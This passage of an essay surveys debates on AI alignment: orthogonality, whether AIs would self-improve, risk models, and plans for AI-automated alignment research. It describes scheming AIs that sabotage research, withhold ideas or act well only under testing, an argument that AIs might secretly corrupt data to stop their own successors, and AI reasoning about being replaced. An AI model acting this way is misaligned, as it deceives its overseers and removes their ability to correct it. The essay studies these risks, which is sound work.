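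Häggström criticised Bostrom's willingness to gamble but agrees with him here. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, because he cannot think of any intellectual ability that would not serve some goal. A superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but it would judge the alternatives by the goal it already has. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which in most situations is its current one.

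Häggström imagines one exception, in which a stronger AI threatens to smash the paperclip maximiser and every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser agrees to care about ecosystems. If it agrees, the stronger AI will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser accepts and rewrites its goal because doing so will result in more paperclips than refusing.

Häggström points out that a thought can be "accessible" to the Go-playing machine in two senses. The machine may be able to consider it, or it may also be able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider any claim that we can, including that the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence will stop it from believing that one. Whether it will agree that killing all humans has negative utility depends on what "utility" means. The claim is false if the word refers to games of Go won. If it refers to the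 balance of pleasure over suffering in the world, the machine may well agree but respond "Yes, but so what", because what it cares about is Go.

Häggström thinks his opponents have one serious reply, which he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order". It requires that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any such agent who knows them must act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström doubts that all three are true but does not rule it out. Because he is not certain that they are, some risk remains, which is all the standard argument requires. He puts the chance of an AI catastrophe within a century at around 10%.

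He is right that the argument is valid if one notion of intelligence can serve in both premises. Asked why the maximiser could not discover a worthier goal and switch to it, he answered that a machine which did so had never been a paperclip maximiser. He concedes that this answer assumes stable final goals are possible, which is part of what he is trying to show. Human experience does not settle the question. People do change their goals after reflection, but usually because of something else they care about, as when someone gives up a career for their family.

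Real AI systems may resemble people in having several conflicting drives and no single clear goal. If so, their aims might change a good deal as they reflect, though not necessarily for the better. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI, discuss this in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. They expect an AI to correct whatever its own drives lead it to regard as a flaw. They point out that a serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined may simply become more dangerous. An AI that began with some vaguely humane goals might even decide on reflection to drop them.

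If the orthogonality thesis is right, almost any starting goal could be stable, whereas if the Tall Order is true, all sufficiently intelligent minds end up with the same goals. Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with an intermediate possibility, that reflection leads minds towards a limited number of stable goals. Alignment would then require starting an AI close enough to a good one.

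If Müller and Cannon's suggestion about reflection is correct, a general AI might improve its own goals without anyone doing alignment research, which would be the simplest way for AI to solve the problem. But the machine would then be following its own view of what is right, not its developers' intentions. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments for the ethical view that humanity should cease to exist. A machine that found those arguments convincing might be fully moral by its own standards and still be what its developers had feared.

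### If alignment is hard, it is hard for AI too

Many accounts of AI risk include Good's intelligence explosion, and they usually assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, objects to this assumption in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He accepts the standard reasons for fearing AI, but argues that they also give an AI reason to fear a more capable successor, which might have different goals and would be better at achieving them. By "fear," he means only that the AI would act as if it were afraid.

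Salib calls the first system AI1 and its successor AI2. If AI1 exists to make paperclips and builds AI2 to collect steel, AI2 may dismantle AI1 for its metal. Giving AI2 a copy of AI1's goal may not help. Developers usually reward a system for what it does itself, so AI1's goal may be to maximize the number of paperclips that AI1 makes. AI2's version of that goal would be to maximize the number that AI2 makes, which would make it a rival to AI1.

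AI1 could instead train AI2 with the same reward signal that shaped AI1, but Salib argues that AI2 might still end up with a different goal because of goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns to pursue something that went along with the reward in training instead of what the developers were rewarding. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers moved the AI to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still gathered all the available keys before opening the last chest. Similarly, AI1 might have learned to value bending metal, while AI2, trained on the same signal, might discover a better method and learn to value casting it. To pass on its actual goal, AI1 would first have to find that goal among the billions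 of numbers inside itself, which is the same obstacle human researchers face.

Whether and when an AI pauses its self-improvement depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, seeing the danger in doing so, and aligning a successor. An AI that sees the danger first will wait until it can align a successor. An AI that can align successors before it sees any danger never has to pause. An AI that can improve itself before it can do either of the others will start at once, then stop if it sees the danger before it can align a successor.

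Salib expects AI to recognize the danger first, then become able to improve itself, and solve alignment last. He reasons that most people can follow the argument for AI risk, but only a few can advance the technology and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time when AI reaches roughly human ability, at least if the AIs get to decide. If alignment is easier than improving AI, the AI could continue without a pause. But people can already improve AI, so they should then soon solve alignment too.

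This argument is right that some accounts of the danger are inconsistent. A pessimist may say that nobody, human or machine, can reliably align a more capable system, yet also expect a misaligned AI to redesign itself repeatedly while keeping its original goal. To keep that goal, the AI would have to act as the developer and align each more capable version of itself. That would solve the technical problem, though for the AI's benefit and not ours. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that AIs able to improve themselves probably will. A defender of that view has to say either that the AI will know how to preserve its goals or that it will accept the risk of losing them.

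An AI could avoid the problem by running on faster chips, adding memory or making better tools, none of which requires retraining the part of itself that contains its goals. It could also make copies of itself for a single task and delete them afterwards. Salib answers that copies with self-centred goals would compete, that large groups often behave in ways that none of their members intended, and that a big enough increase in speed might change a system's priorities. He adds that people would be more likely to notice an AI building its own chip factory. These are reasons for caution, but an AI could reasonably judge such changes much safer than designing a new mind. The changes might also be enough to make it dangerous, since Amodei's "country of geniuses" owes much of its power to numbers and speed.

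An AI might also be better placed than we are to align a successor. It could experiment on copies of itself and compare their behaviour with its own, and its goal might be far simpler than human values. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI may eventually understand its own internal numbers well enough to edit them, or design a more comprehensible kind of AI. Salib's argument depends on alignment being about as hard for an AI as for a person of similar ability, but he doesn't measure this. However, a pessimist who uses this reply must accept that AI may be unusually good at alignment research. Plans for AI to align its successors on our behalf depend on the same ability.

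Even if an AI would rather not have a successor, its developers may build one anyway. Salib admits that people could push AI past human ability themselves, and that competition between companies and countries encourages them to. AI writes code for Anthropic because people ask it to, and an AI's reluctance would matter only if it could refuse or obstruct the work. Salib suggests that AIs might sabotage human research, for example by corrupting data or adding bugs. Developers whose AI secretly sabotages their work have already lost control of it, though Salib presents the sabotage as a way for AI to save people from themselves.

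Finally, an AI may not care much about preserving its goals. A system that only wants to finish today's task has little reason to care what its successor wants. It also has less reason to resist when people try to correct or replace it, so this reply gives up some of the case for danger that it was meant to defend. Salib leaves aside tools that have no model of their own goals. He thinks people might use such tools to improve AI and regards that as a serious danger, but he does not count it as self-improvement.

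An AI that does care might still gamble. Suppose it expects to achieve an amount *u* of its goal if it stays as it is, and an amount *U* if it creates a successor that shares the goal. If a successor with a different goal would achieve nothing that the AI values, and *p* is the chance that the successor shares its goal, then creating one is worthwhile if

*p* × *U* > *u*, which means *p* > *u*/*U*.

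A successor a hundred times as effective would be worth creating even if the chance that it shared the goal were only 2%. This applies Bostrom's calculation about humanity launching superintelligence to an AI. Like humanity, the AI might do better to wait until the odds improve, and unlike people, it does not age while it waits. But if its developers are about to replace it with a new model, *u* is close to zero, so it would lose little by taking the risk. An AI that sees the danger might therefore still create a successor. Salib has shown that pessimists need to treat alignment as equally hard throughout their argument, unless they can explain why it is easier for AI.

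### High risk now, low risk later

People who fear AI often say that preventing a catastrophe matters more than almost anything else, because without one humanity could flourish for millions of years. They usually treat the high risk as a reason to prioritise prevention. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that high risk weakens the case for doing so, because a civilisation that faces it every century will probably not last long enough to have a vast future.

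His simplest model, which he takes from the philosopher Toby Ord, has two quantities. Let *v* be the value of one century of human life and *r* the risk that humanity dies out in any given century, and suppose that both stay the same for ever. Humanity has a chance of 1 − *r* of surviving this century, (1 − *r*)² of surviving the next one as well, and so on. If a century counts only when humanity survives it, the expected value of the future is

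*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20% per century, this is *v* × 0.8/0.2, or 4*v*, so the whole future is worth only four centuries. Many experts have given estimates of about 20%. For example, the median estimate among participants at a 2008 Oxford conference was a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100. If the risk were 0.1% per century, the future would be worth 999 centuries.

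Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves all later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything afterwards, which adds up to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The risk *r* cancels out because a higher *r* means more danger to remove but less of a future to save, and the two effects balance exactly. Halving this century's risk raises the value of the future from 4*v* to 4.5*v* if the risk is 20%, and from 49*v* to 49.5*v* if it is 2%. The gain in both cases is worth half a century. Even removing this century's risk is worth only one century, which is a great deal but not astronomical.

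Thorstad then makes the assumptions more generous. If the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries that have passed, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth 4.5*v*. The same proportional cut to a 0.2% risk is worth almost 50,000*v*, so on this assumption pessimism greatly reduces the value of making people safer. He also considers an action that cuts the risk by a tenth in every future century. With constant value and a risk of 20%, that action is worth only about 0.56*v*.

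One change to the model does make high risk compatible with astronomical stakes. The time of perils is the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Suppose that the danger lasts *N* centuries, including this one, and that the risk afterwards is *s* per century. A future that begins in safety is worth *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*. Cutting this century's risk by *f* still adds *fr* to the chance of surviving it, but humanity must then survive *N* − 1 more dangerous centuries before it reaches safety. Most of the benefit is therefore

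*fr* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*.

A smaller term, never more than *fv*, covers the dangerous centuries themselves. For a tenth off a starting risk of 20%, the total comes to:

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

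The risk argument requires the danger to be short and people to be very safe afterwards. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces this danger only for a weekend, so it makes sense for them to do almost anything to survive it. The other faces it all year, so their survival is practically impossible and they might as well enjoy the time they have left.

So people who believe in both high risk and astronomical stakes need a reason to expect safety soon. Thorstad examines three and finds them weak. Humanity might become wiser, but the improvements people can point to, such as better representation for future generations, are far too small. Richer societies might spend more on safety, but much of the danger comes from new technology, and some safety research creates new risks. Settlements on other planets would protect against asteroids, but probably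 not against a hostile superintelligence.

Thorstad's argument applies only to people who rest their case about AI risk on the millions of years to come. Someone who counts only people alive today, as Bostrom's calculation does, can justify avoiding extinction without assuming a long future. Thorstad allows that some work on existential risk may be worth its cost for the sake of living people alone.

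### Counting on AI to end the danger

Those people can also answer that AI itself might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that could manage every existential risk. Thorstad mentions this answer in a footnote but sets it aside as too large a subject for his paper. It extends Bostrom's claim that superintelligence would reduce other dangers. It also looks like selective optimism, because it bases the hope of lasting safety on the technology that people fear most.

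The two beliefs are consistent if the hope depends on the first superintelligence being aligned. They also share Bostrom's premise that a superintelligence will keep the goal it starts with.

In Thorstad's model, this amounts to a single dangerous century. When *N* is 1, the full value of cutting the risk by a fraction *f* simplifies to *frv*/*s*, which rises with *r*. If the later risk is 0.1%, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth 20*v*, and cutting a 50% risk by a tenth is worth 50*v*. Under this assumption, pessimism about the present strengthens the case for reducing risk, as people had supposed.

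However, this answer depends on AI doing a great deal. A risk of 0.1% per century means that humanity can expect to last about 100,000 years. During that time, the AI would have to prevent wars and engineered plagues, stop anyone from building a dangerous rival, and keep every later version of itself aligned. Anyone who relies on this answer is assuming that AI will solve both alignment and governance for that long. If they also think that AI will be no help with either problem in the next ten years, they need to explain the difference.

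They could say that the later AI will already be trustworthy, whereas nobody can yet be sure that today's systems are. That is a good reason to be more careful with their help, but it does not show that the help of today's systems would be worthless.

Salib's problem also applies here. Suppose the AI creates one new generation of itself each century, and each generation has a 1% chance of being misaligned and destroying humanity. The later risk is then at least 1% per century, and the value of cutting today's 20% risk by a tenth falls from 20*v* to 2*v*. With ten generations per century, the later risk is almost 10% and the value falls to about 0.2*v*. Lasting safety therefore requires either a nearly perfect method of alignment or an AI that stops creating more capable successors. Someone who believes that aligning a more capable system will always be risky can expect AI to end the danger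 only if they also expect it to stop creating such systems.

The hope also depends on who controls the AI. A single entity powerful enough to prevent every catastrophe would be powerful enough to rule everyone, even if its AI were perfectly aligned.

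## The view that AI can do the alignment work

Someone who finds it odd to expect AI to cure disease but not to solve alignment could resolve this by becoming more optimistic about alignment. Alignment researchers read papers, write code, run experiments and argue about the results. If AI will soon do all of this in biology as well as the best people do, it should be able to do it in alignment too. This is the idea behind automated alignment research, in which AI systems do the research needed to align later, more capable systems.

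At most, the argument shows that AI will be able to do alignment research, not that it will find a solution or work honestly. Defenders of the idea mostly accept this, and much of their writing is about how to get reliable work from such a system.

### From Leike's proposal to the plans of 2026

In 2022 Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, suggested that people might not be able to solve the whole alignment problem themselves, and might not need to. They could aim instead for a "minimum viable product", a business term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. Here that would be an AI just capable and aligned enough to speed up alignment research and then help align its successors.

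An AI doing alignment research would not have to be smarter than the best experts, because it would work faster and in many copies. It would not have to be perfectly aligned either. It could do research without access to the open internet, and it would still be useful if it withheld some of its knowledge. Leike also told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2023 that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, "including alignment research". He thought people could therefore ask an AI for a million ideas and keep the best. A person or another AI would still have to read them all.

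OpenAI adopted the plan that year. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led its Superalignment team, which aimed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". According to OpenAI, the team would look for a training method that worked on tasks too hard for people to judge unaided. It would then search the resulting system for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train some models to be misaligned to test whether its methods caught them. OpenAI gave the programme four years, but Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, less than a year after it began, and the company disbanded the team. Leike, who complained publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, moved to Anthropic.

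Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked with the team, defended the approach a few weeks later in *IIIc. Superalignment* (2024). He proposes that people first align "somewhat-superhuman" systems by improving on today's methods. If they could trust those systems, they would then have millions of automated researchers to work out how to align vastly superhuman ones. He gives the first step a "pretty reasonable shot" and worries much more about the second, because he thinks AI might go from roughly human level to vastly superhuman in less than a year.

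The leading companies still have plans of this kind. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher and says it could also do alignment research. OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to move safely from such a researcher to AI that fully runs its own improvement. Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that building the automated researcher and "iterating with it on the alignment problem" are part of the company's most urgent priority. Anthropic already uses copies of its model Claude to do some alignment research, and its *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) presents this as a way for safety research to keep pace as AI begins to build itself. Google DeepMind's safety plan also relies on AI to help people judge the work of stronger AI.

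### One generation at a time

The details differ, but the procedure goes roughly like this:

1. People use existing methods to align a system that is about as good at research as they are.
2. Many copies of that system do alignment research, and people check the results.
3. Developers use the findings to train a slightly more capable system, while the older one helps to supervise the training and look for signs of misalignment.
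4. People and AI together produce a safety assessment, which is an overall estimate, built from many pieces of evidence, of how likely the new system is to be misaligned.
5. If that likelihood is low enough, the new system takes over the research and the process repeats from step 2.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) describes and criticises a version of the plan in which people finally hand over primary responsibility once AI outperforms them at all the relevant tasks. In a more limited plan, people could let automated researchers work without interruption and intervene only when they saw a problem.

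Each new system should be only a little more capable than its supervisors. Aschenbrenner compares people supervising a true superintelligence to a first-grader supervising someone with a doctorate. He compares people supervising the first somewhat-superhuman systems to a smart high-school student supervising that person, who has a chance, especially with help. For example, nobody can search a million lines of unfamiliar code for a hidden flaw, but a programmer can check one suspicious line if an AI assistant points to it. Aschenbrenner expects such help to work less well when a system has ideas its supervisors cannot understand, as if it had invented quantum physics and they knew only Newton's.

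The drawback of smaller steps is that it takes more of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reaching superintelligence takes ten steps and each has a 2% chance of producing a misaligned system that nobody notices. The chance that every step succeeds is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Twenty smaller steps with a 0.5% risk each would raise it to 90%, but twenty steps with a 1.5% risk each would lower it to 74%. Smaller steps reduce the total risk only if the risk per step falls faster than the number of steps rises. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a scenario in which risk grows over successive steps, as the occasional misalignment of today's models compounds when they build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood.

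### Carlsmith on what people can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the plan in detail in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He points out that people generally imagine AI gradually taking over the work of improving AI, and hardly anyone imagines humans building a superintelligence directly. It is therefore natural to ask whether AI could take over alignment work in the same way. Someone who expects AI to take over the work of improving AI, but dismisses the idea that it could do alignment work without giving a reason, is being selectively optimistic.

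He also argues that Leike's path is at least as promising as relying on people alone. If people can build an aligned superintelligence by themselves, they can also build an aligned AI that is only as good at research as they are, because that is no harder. Leike's path might also work even if people could never align a superintelligence without help.

Whether it does work depends heavily on whether people can recognise good alignment research when an AI produces it. Developers can train a system on their judgements of its work, and even without such training, they can improve a system much more easily if they can tell when it has done well. Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it:

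| How people judge the work | Fields that rely on this | Alignment research of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| They see whether a number improves | Training a model to predict text | Making a model flatter its users less often |
| They run experiments or check proofs | Biology, physics, mathematics | Testing whether training on insecure code makes a model misbehave elsewhere |
| They think and argue about it | Philosophy, forecasting the distant future | Working out how a future AI might deceive its developers |

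Much of what Carlsmith calls empirical alignment research belongs in the middle row. Experiments let researchers discard ideas that do not fit the results, and formal methods let them check a proof step by step without trusting whoever wrote it. Both have helped scientists agree and make steady progress. Alignment researchers even have some advantages over biologists. They can inspect and alter any part of a model, and they can run experiments at computer speed instead of waiting for cells to grow.

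Conceptual alignment research belongs in the bottom row because of how people have to judge it, regardless of how much insight it takes to produce. Relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but physicists could check Einstein's mathematics and test his predictions. Nobody can yet run an experiment that would show whether a strategy for aligning superintelligence is sound. Carlsmith doubts that human judgement is good enough here, because philosophers have argued about some questions for centuries without agreeing. He still expects the path to safe superintelligence to require a good deal of conceptual work. Even a safety assessment is partly conceptual, since someone has to decide what the evidence shows overall.

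The middle row is relevant to anyone who expects AI to cure disease. A company that wants AI to do first-rate biology has to learn how to judge fuzzy scientific work, and Carlsmith expects the methods to carry over to empirical alignment research. If he is right, the prospect of cures is a reason for hope about at least part of alignment. But he warns that a mistake about whether a system is safe may allow no second attempt, whereas one in ordinary AI research may waste a training run. He adds that companies might automate AI research first and turn to biology only after AI has become dangerous.

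### Using experiments to automate the rest

Carlsmith's main hope is that AI can do a vast amount of empirical research on how to judge conceptual work. Researchers could, for example, keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then test whether physicists who know little string theory can use the AI to reach those results. If a method such as debate between two AIs lets the physicists find the right answer, it might also help people judge alignment research they cannot assess alone. Philosophers could plant subtle mistakes in arguments and test whether AI helps readers catch them. An AI trained only on data from before a certain date could try to forecast events that have happened since.

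Other experiments would study the AI instead of its answers. Suppose researchers can judge answers to physics problems at two levels of difficulty but not at a third. They could train an AI on the first level, see how it behaves on the second, and use what they learn to predict its behaviour on the third. They could also look for signs in its internal workings that it is trying to deceive them.

Carlsmith thinks this is no more circular than building an AI that can do physics without first doing a lot of physics. He is "cautiously optimistic" that people can build a trustworthy automated researcher without major conceptual breakthroughs. But he admits that the experiments are hardest to run in the fields most like conceptual alignment research, because those fields have few agreed answers. People would also have to make a conceptual judgment that alignment is similar enough to string theory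 before relying on a method that worked there.

The empirical part may also be smaller than it looks. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) counts designing tests and measurements as conceptual work, although researchers now do it alongside their experiments and often find it the hardest part. He puts making a particular system more aligned, for example by supplying better training data, in a separate category. Once somebody has decided what to measure, AI can probably do much of the remaining empirical work. Anthropic's first experiments fit this description, since *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports progress on a problem chosen because it had a single objective score.

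### How the plan could fail

Carlsmith thinks that an AI capable of escaping human control would probably also be capable of first-rate alignment research. It would eventually have to align its own successors, which is the problem Salib raised. So before a disaster, somebody would probably have had an AI able to help. He mainly asks why they might not have got that help.

The people supervising an AI may be unable to judge its alignment work. Even without plans of its own, an AI trained to please them can learn to tell them what they already believe or to cheat on their tests, or it may produce work they don't know how to interpret.

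The AI may also have been scheming, which means deceiving its developers to gain power. A schemer could sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas. People usually judge work partly by what they know about its source. A detective may believe a suspect's detailed alibi because few people could invent such a consistent story, but a superintelligence could. Similarly, a review that catches a colleague's honest mistakes may miss bugs the colleague hid on purpose.

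Carlsmith considers three ways around this problem. The first AIs good enough for the work may not be schemers, particularly if they resemble the models of 2025, which he thought very unlikely to be scheming. Or developers may detect scheming and train it away. As a last resort, they could use a schemer on problems where they can check every answer, while blocking its chances to do harm. He writes that this idea "should scare us" and that people should look for another plan first. One way to detect scheming is to read the reasoning that models write down, but Pachocki reports that this is becoming less reliable at OpenAI, partly because its models are getting better at manipulating that reasoning and partly because they can do more without it.

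Automated alignment research could also fail for more mundane reasons. Alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of excellent work to learn from. Developers might skip the tedious engineering needed to make an AI good at alignment research. They might also build a trustworthy automated researcher and then give it too little time or computing power. Carlsmith's only answer to these problems is to put in the work and make the time. He still favours trying very hard, because he finds the alternatives no more comforting. The alternatives he considers are to hope that alignment turns out to be easy, pause AI development for a long time, or try to copy human brains into computers so that fast digital people could do the research.

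### Useful but not yet dangerous

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls Pachocki's position circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. Pachocki was writing mainly about defending people against other AI systems, but the objection applies to automated alignment research too. Automated alignment research avoids this circularity if AI becomes good enough to help before it becomes able to take over.

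In a companion essay, Carlsmith calls this range of capability the "sweet spot". An AI is in it if it could greatly improve people's ability to deal with the alignment problem but could not disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. Better precautions therefore bring more capable AIs into the range. Aschenbrenner suggests disconnecting the computers from outside networks and using trusted, weaker AIs to monitor stronger ones, and this monitoring might take as much computing power as the work itself. Carlsmith calls the range above the sweet spot the "spicy zone", where AI could take over and people depend on its choosing not to. AI could still help there, but only if people had already made enough progress in shaping its motives.

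If people can slow AI down for only a limited time, there is a case for doing it inside the range, when each month of delay allows a month of safety research by AI, rather than earlier, when the work would be mostly human. Carlsmith does not regard this as decisive. An early pause might give companies and governments practice and make the next one easier, and people have good reason to doubt anyone who rushes toward dangerous AI while promising to stop at the last moment.

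The range may also not exist, because AI might become able to take over before it is much use for alignment. Or AI might pass through the range too quickly for anyone to benefit. Forecasts made in September 2026 give some cause for concern. OpenAI says it already has the equivalent of a research intern, which can carry out well-defined tasks under direction, but it does not expect an automated researcher until March 2028. The swarm that Amodei worries about could be able to take over the internet in 2027. Taking over the internet is less than disempowering humanity, and both forecasts are rough guesses by the companies. If both are right, though, AI will become seriously dangerous before an automated researcher is available to help with alignment.

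### Whether companies would commit the labour

An AI that is willing and able to do alignment research will still do only the work its owners give it. AI companies employ many talented people, and most of them work on making AI more capable. Critics doubt that the companies would use AI researchers differently. A company that felt it could not spare people for safety because a rival was a few months behind would probably feel the same about its AIs. The fate of the Superalignment team supports this doubt, and Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that no laboratory had shown much willingness to make sacrifices for safety.

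One reply is that companies need not raise the share of research effort that goes to alignment. If that share is 5% today, 5% of a far larger effort might be enough. But capability research would grow as well. Suppose that, at today's pace, alignment needs another ten years of work and dangerous AI is six years away. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, alignment takes one year and dangerous AI is about seven months away, so it still comes first. In this example, alignment can be solved in time only if AI speeds up alignment research more than it speeds up capability research.

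AI might speed up alignment research more than capability research. Carlsmith notes that alignment experiments often need much less computing power than capability experiments. Once AI has made research labour plentiful, a shortage of computing power could therefore slow capability research more. If alignment research became twenty times faster in the example and capability research only ten times faster, alignment would be ready in six months, about five weeks before the danger. This advantage could disappear if aligning AI required retraining large models from scratch.

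Companies may also behave differently when the danger is close. In July 2026, after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it improved security and monitoring. In August it again restricted work on its new model, Astra. According to OpenAI, the computing power that Astra-class models used for this kind of training fell by 59% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. OpenAI concluded that computing power left idle by new controls will naturally be put to other uses. Those uses might include safety research, but someone would have to choose to use it that way.

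Commercial interest may motivate some of the alignment work, since a company cannot easily sell an AI that ignores instructions, and Pachocki expects doubts about monitoring to hold back AI progress generally. This gives companies a reason to fix the failures they notice, but much less reason to study failures that would appear only in a superintelligence. Pachocki therefore wants binding safety standards as well as voluntary slowdowns, and Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Both positions depend a good deal on what governments and competitors do.

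### What has to hold

For the plan to succeed, people must be able to judge the research, the first automated researcher must be trustworthy, and there must be enough time. The first two can partly make up for each other, because people can use an AI they distrust if they can check every result, and can accept some results they cannot follow if they have good reason to trust the AI. The danger is greatest when people have little ability to judge the research and the AI is not very trustworthy. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even an honest AI's work would contain errors that nobody detects.

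AI can't do the alignment work without enough time. If AI goes from human level to vastly superhuman in a year, as Aschenbrenner fears, and this takes ten generations, each generation has about five weeks to align the next.

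## The view that alignment cannot be handed to AI

Several writers think people cannot safely delegate alignment to AI. If they are right, extra time would not help much. They point to differences between alignment and disease that would justify expecting AI to cure disease but not to solve alignment. Some of their reasons assume a deceitful AI, but others would apply even to an honest one.

### Too weak to help or too dangerous to trust

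Yudkowsky and Soares put the case bluntly in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, quotes the central passage and replies to it. Their argument is roughly:

1. A merely human-level AI could not solve the alignment problem.
2. An AI that could solve it would have to be smarter than humanity's geniuses.
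3. People should not build such an AI, and could not trust it, before they had solved alignment.
4. So people cannot get the solution from an AI until they already have it.

In Carlsmith's terms, they think no AI falls in the sweet spot. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the book's online supplement, argues that a solution would probably require a much better understanding of intelligence and how to build it, and that scientists have made only a little progress on that in seventy years. An AI that could do the rest would also be capable of strategy and deception, so people would struggle to tell an honest solution from a trap.

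They add that rejecting bad plans does not produce good ones. Developers who send back every plan with a visible flaw may end up with a plan too complicated for them to see its flaw. Suppose an AI is asked for a million proposals, as Leike suggests, and, to use invented numbers, one in a thousand is sound. If reviewers accept every sound proposal and reject 95% of the others, they will accept 1,000 sound proposals and about 50,000 unsound ones, so about 98% of the accepted proposals will be unsound. Most candidate drugs fail too, but drug companies can keep testing the remaining ones on patients.

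Clymer mainly rejects step 2. He thinks people need only agents they can trust with research tasks that would take a human expert about a year. These agents could build a system that people can trust with two-year tasks, and that system could then build a better one. Many one-year agents could grade a two-year agent together. They could also test it on questions with known answers, such as forecasts of past events, so they need not be as clever as the system they grade. Like Leike, Clymer expects numbers and speed to make up for a lack of genius. Ten thousand copies of an excellent researcher, working at ten times human speed, would do 100,000 years' worth of research in a year. But they would do only ten years' worth of any work in which each step depends on the one before, and he allows that this might matter a lot.

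Clymer also answers step 3. He thinks the main fear is about how AI will behave in situations very different from its training, such as suddenly having the power to overthrow governments. An agent that has practised on one-year research tasks is not in such a situation when it does similar ones. Clymer admits that it might scheme anyway, but he sees no reason to be confident that it will.

This reply resolves the circularity if such agents can exist, which is an empirical question. One of Clymer's readers doubted that they can, because an agent capable of a year's valuable research would have to be a general reasoner and could therefore ask itself why it was doing the work. The plan also requires someone to establish that the two-year agent is trustworthy.

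### Testing a drug from an untrustworthy source

Distrust matters less when people can test a product without relying on its maker. If an AI with doubtful motives proposes a new drug, chemists can make the drug and doctors can test it on cells, then animals, then volunteers. The doctors can see whether the volunteers recover even if the AI is dishonest.

Ordinary drug trials can miss rare or delayed harms, so they protect people better against an AI that makes mistakes than against one trying to get a poison approved. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000, which would harm a million people if a billion took the drug. A hostile AI that understood biology better than any doctor might also design a molecule whose harm appeared only after ten years.

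Still, an AI system, unlike a drug in a clinical trial, might recognise that it is being tested and behave well only until it is approved. Soares (2023), in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, compares the problem to choosing a dictator. A country considering Bob might first make him mock-dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power. But Bob knows the townspeople can still beat him up or deny him the job, so his good behaviour is weak evidence about what he would do with an army.

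People can check some alignment research directly, such as a proof or a bug report, much as they can check a drug. Distrust of AI does the most damage to what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking about it.

### Honest mistakes

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues worry that an AI with no hidden agenda could produce work that convinces people a dangerous system is safe. They set aside scheming and the case in which the research fails and everybody knows it.

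The argument starts by distinguishing different kinds of research task. A "crisp" task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success. A "fuzzy" task lacks such criteria, though people may still judge it well. Almost everyone can recognise a picture of a bus, for example, but nobody can specify exactly what makes it one. A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy task on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so people's approval is poor evidence of success. Scientists often face such tasks. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that a "luminiferous aether" carried light, and physicists gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

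One alignment task that is hard to supervise is deciding what a measurement shows. Researchers can't give a powerful AI chances to do serious harm and count how often it takes them. They have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, signals inside the model, or experiments on weaker models deliberately made misaligned. Someone must then judge how much these results show about the powerful AI.

Medicine uses proxies too, but doctors can eventually compare them with what happens to patients. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to prevent deaths, but a large trial found that the drugs increased them. Running an equivalent trial on a superintelligence would mean releasing it and risking people's lives.

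Human researchers face the same problem, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect errors in AI research to be harder to find:

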